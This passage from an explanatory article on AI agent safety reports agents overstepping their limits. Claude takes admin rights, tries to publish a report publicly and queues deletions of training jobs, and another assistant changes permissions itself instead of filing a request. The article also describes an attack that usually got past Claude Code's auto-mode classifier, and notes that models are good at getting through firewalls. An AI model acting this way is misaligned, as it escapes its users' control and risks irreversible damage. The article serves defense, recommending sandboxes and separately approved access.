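The testers had prepared the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models had faced them before. They also used their own browser connection, which left out safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have released newer models since. The comparison is therefore not a good basis for choosing between their current products.

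Willison worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, because prompt injection involves someone deliberately looking for a weakness. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and said he would love to be proved wrong, but he described a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could prevent.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that usually got past auto mode. According to a correction in Willison (2026), *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the agent hadn't followed the attacker's instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but it shows that an agent must do more than resist hostile instructions to stay safe around hostile material.

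Willison agreed with Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network connections and keep passwords and other credentials out of reach. An agent can't reveal a password it never had, even if an attacker gains full control of the agent, but it also can't do any work that needs the password. For the shop, withholding access could mean giving the assistant no way to choose where a refund goes. The payment code would always return money to the original card, whatever the customer's email contained.

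### Agents that exceed their task

An agent may attempt something its user didn't want even without hostile text. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode blocked inside the company. One was the billing request for which Claude chose a role with full administrative control. In another, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing system and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. After each block, Claude found a safer way to continue or asked the user.

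The report, the processes and the billing account were all connected to work someone had requested. In at least the first two cases, a fixed limit could also have prevented the harm. A network rule could have blocked the public site, and an account without administrative rights could not have granted such rights. But someone would have had to set each limit in advance, without blocking other work that needed the same access.

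Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often Claude exceeds its task or how often auto mode misses it. At Gusto, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Some of those refusals may have been false alarms, and others may have blocked actions the user wanted.

Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a similar case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that files requests for access to company software. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that a deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had told it to, and no hostile text was involved.

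Vuppala's solution separates asking for access from granting it. In his example, an employee named Emily needs to view a customer's dashboard. The assistant gets permission to submit one request, to view that dashboard only, and the permission expires if unused. A designated person approves the request. A separate service, whose credentials the assistant never receives, then changes Emily's access using the approved record rather than the assistant's description of it. If the assistant tries to make the change itself, the application refuses, whether the attempt was prompted by a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning.

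He also warns that an approval is worthless if the agent can click the approval button. For risky requests, he recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a physical device. Even then, Emily's approval covers only the request she saw, and a request involving a different dashboard needs a new approval.

The same separation would work for refunds. The assistant could submit a request naming the customer, order and amount, and the payment service could check it against the shop's records before paying. The service could also recognize a repeated request, as Vuppala's does, so it wouldn't pay Maria twice if the assistant retried after a lost connection.

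This protection depends on the assistant having no other way to reach the money. Willison notes that leading models have become very good at getting through firewalls when they think the instructions come from a credible source. A shop that keeps its payment credentials on the same computer as the assistant relies on the assistant not to look for them. Keeping them on a separate service with its own checks gives the shop a second limit if the first one fails.
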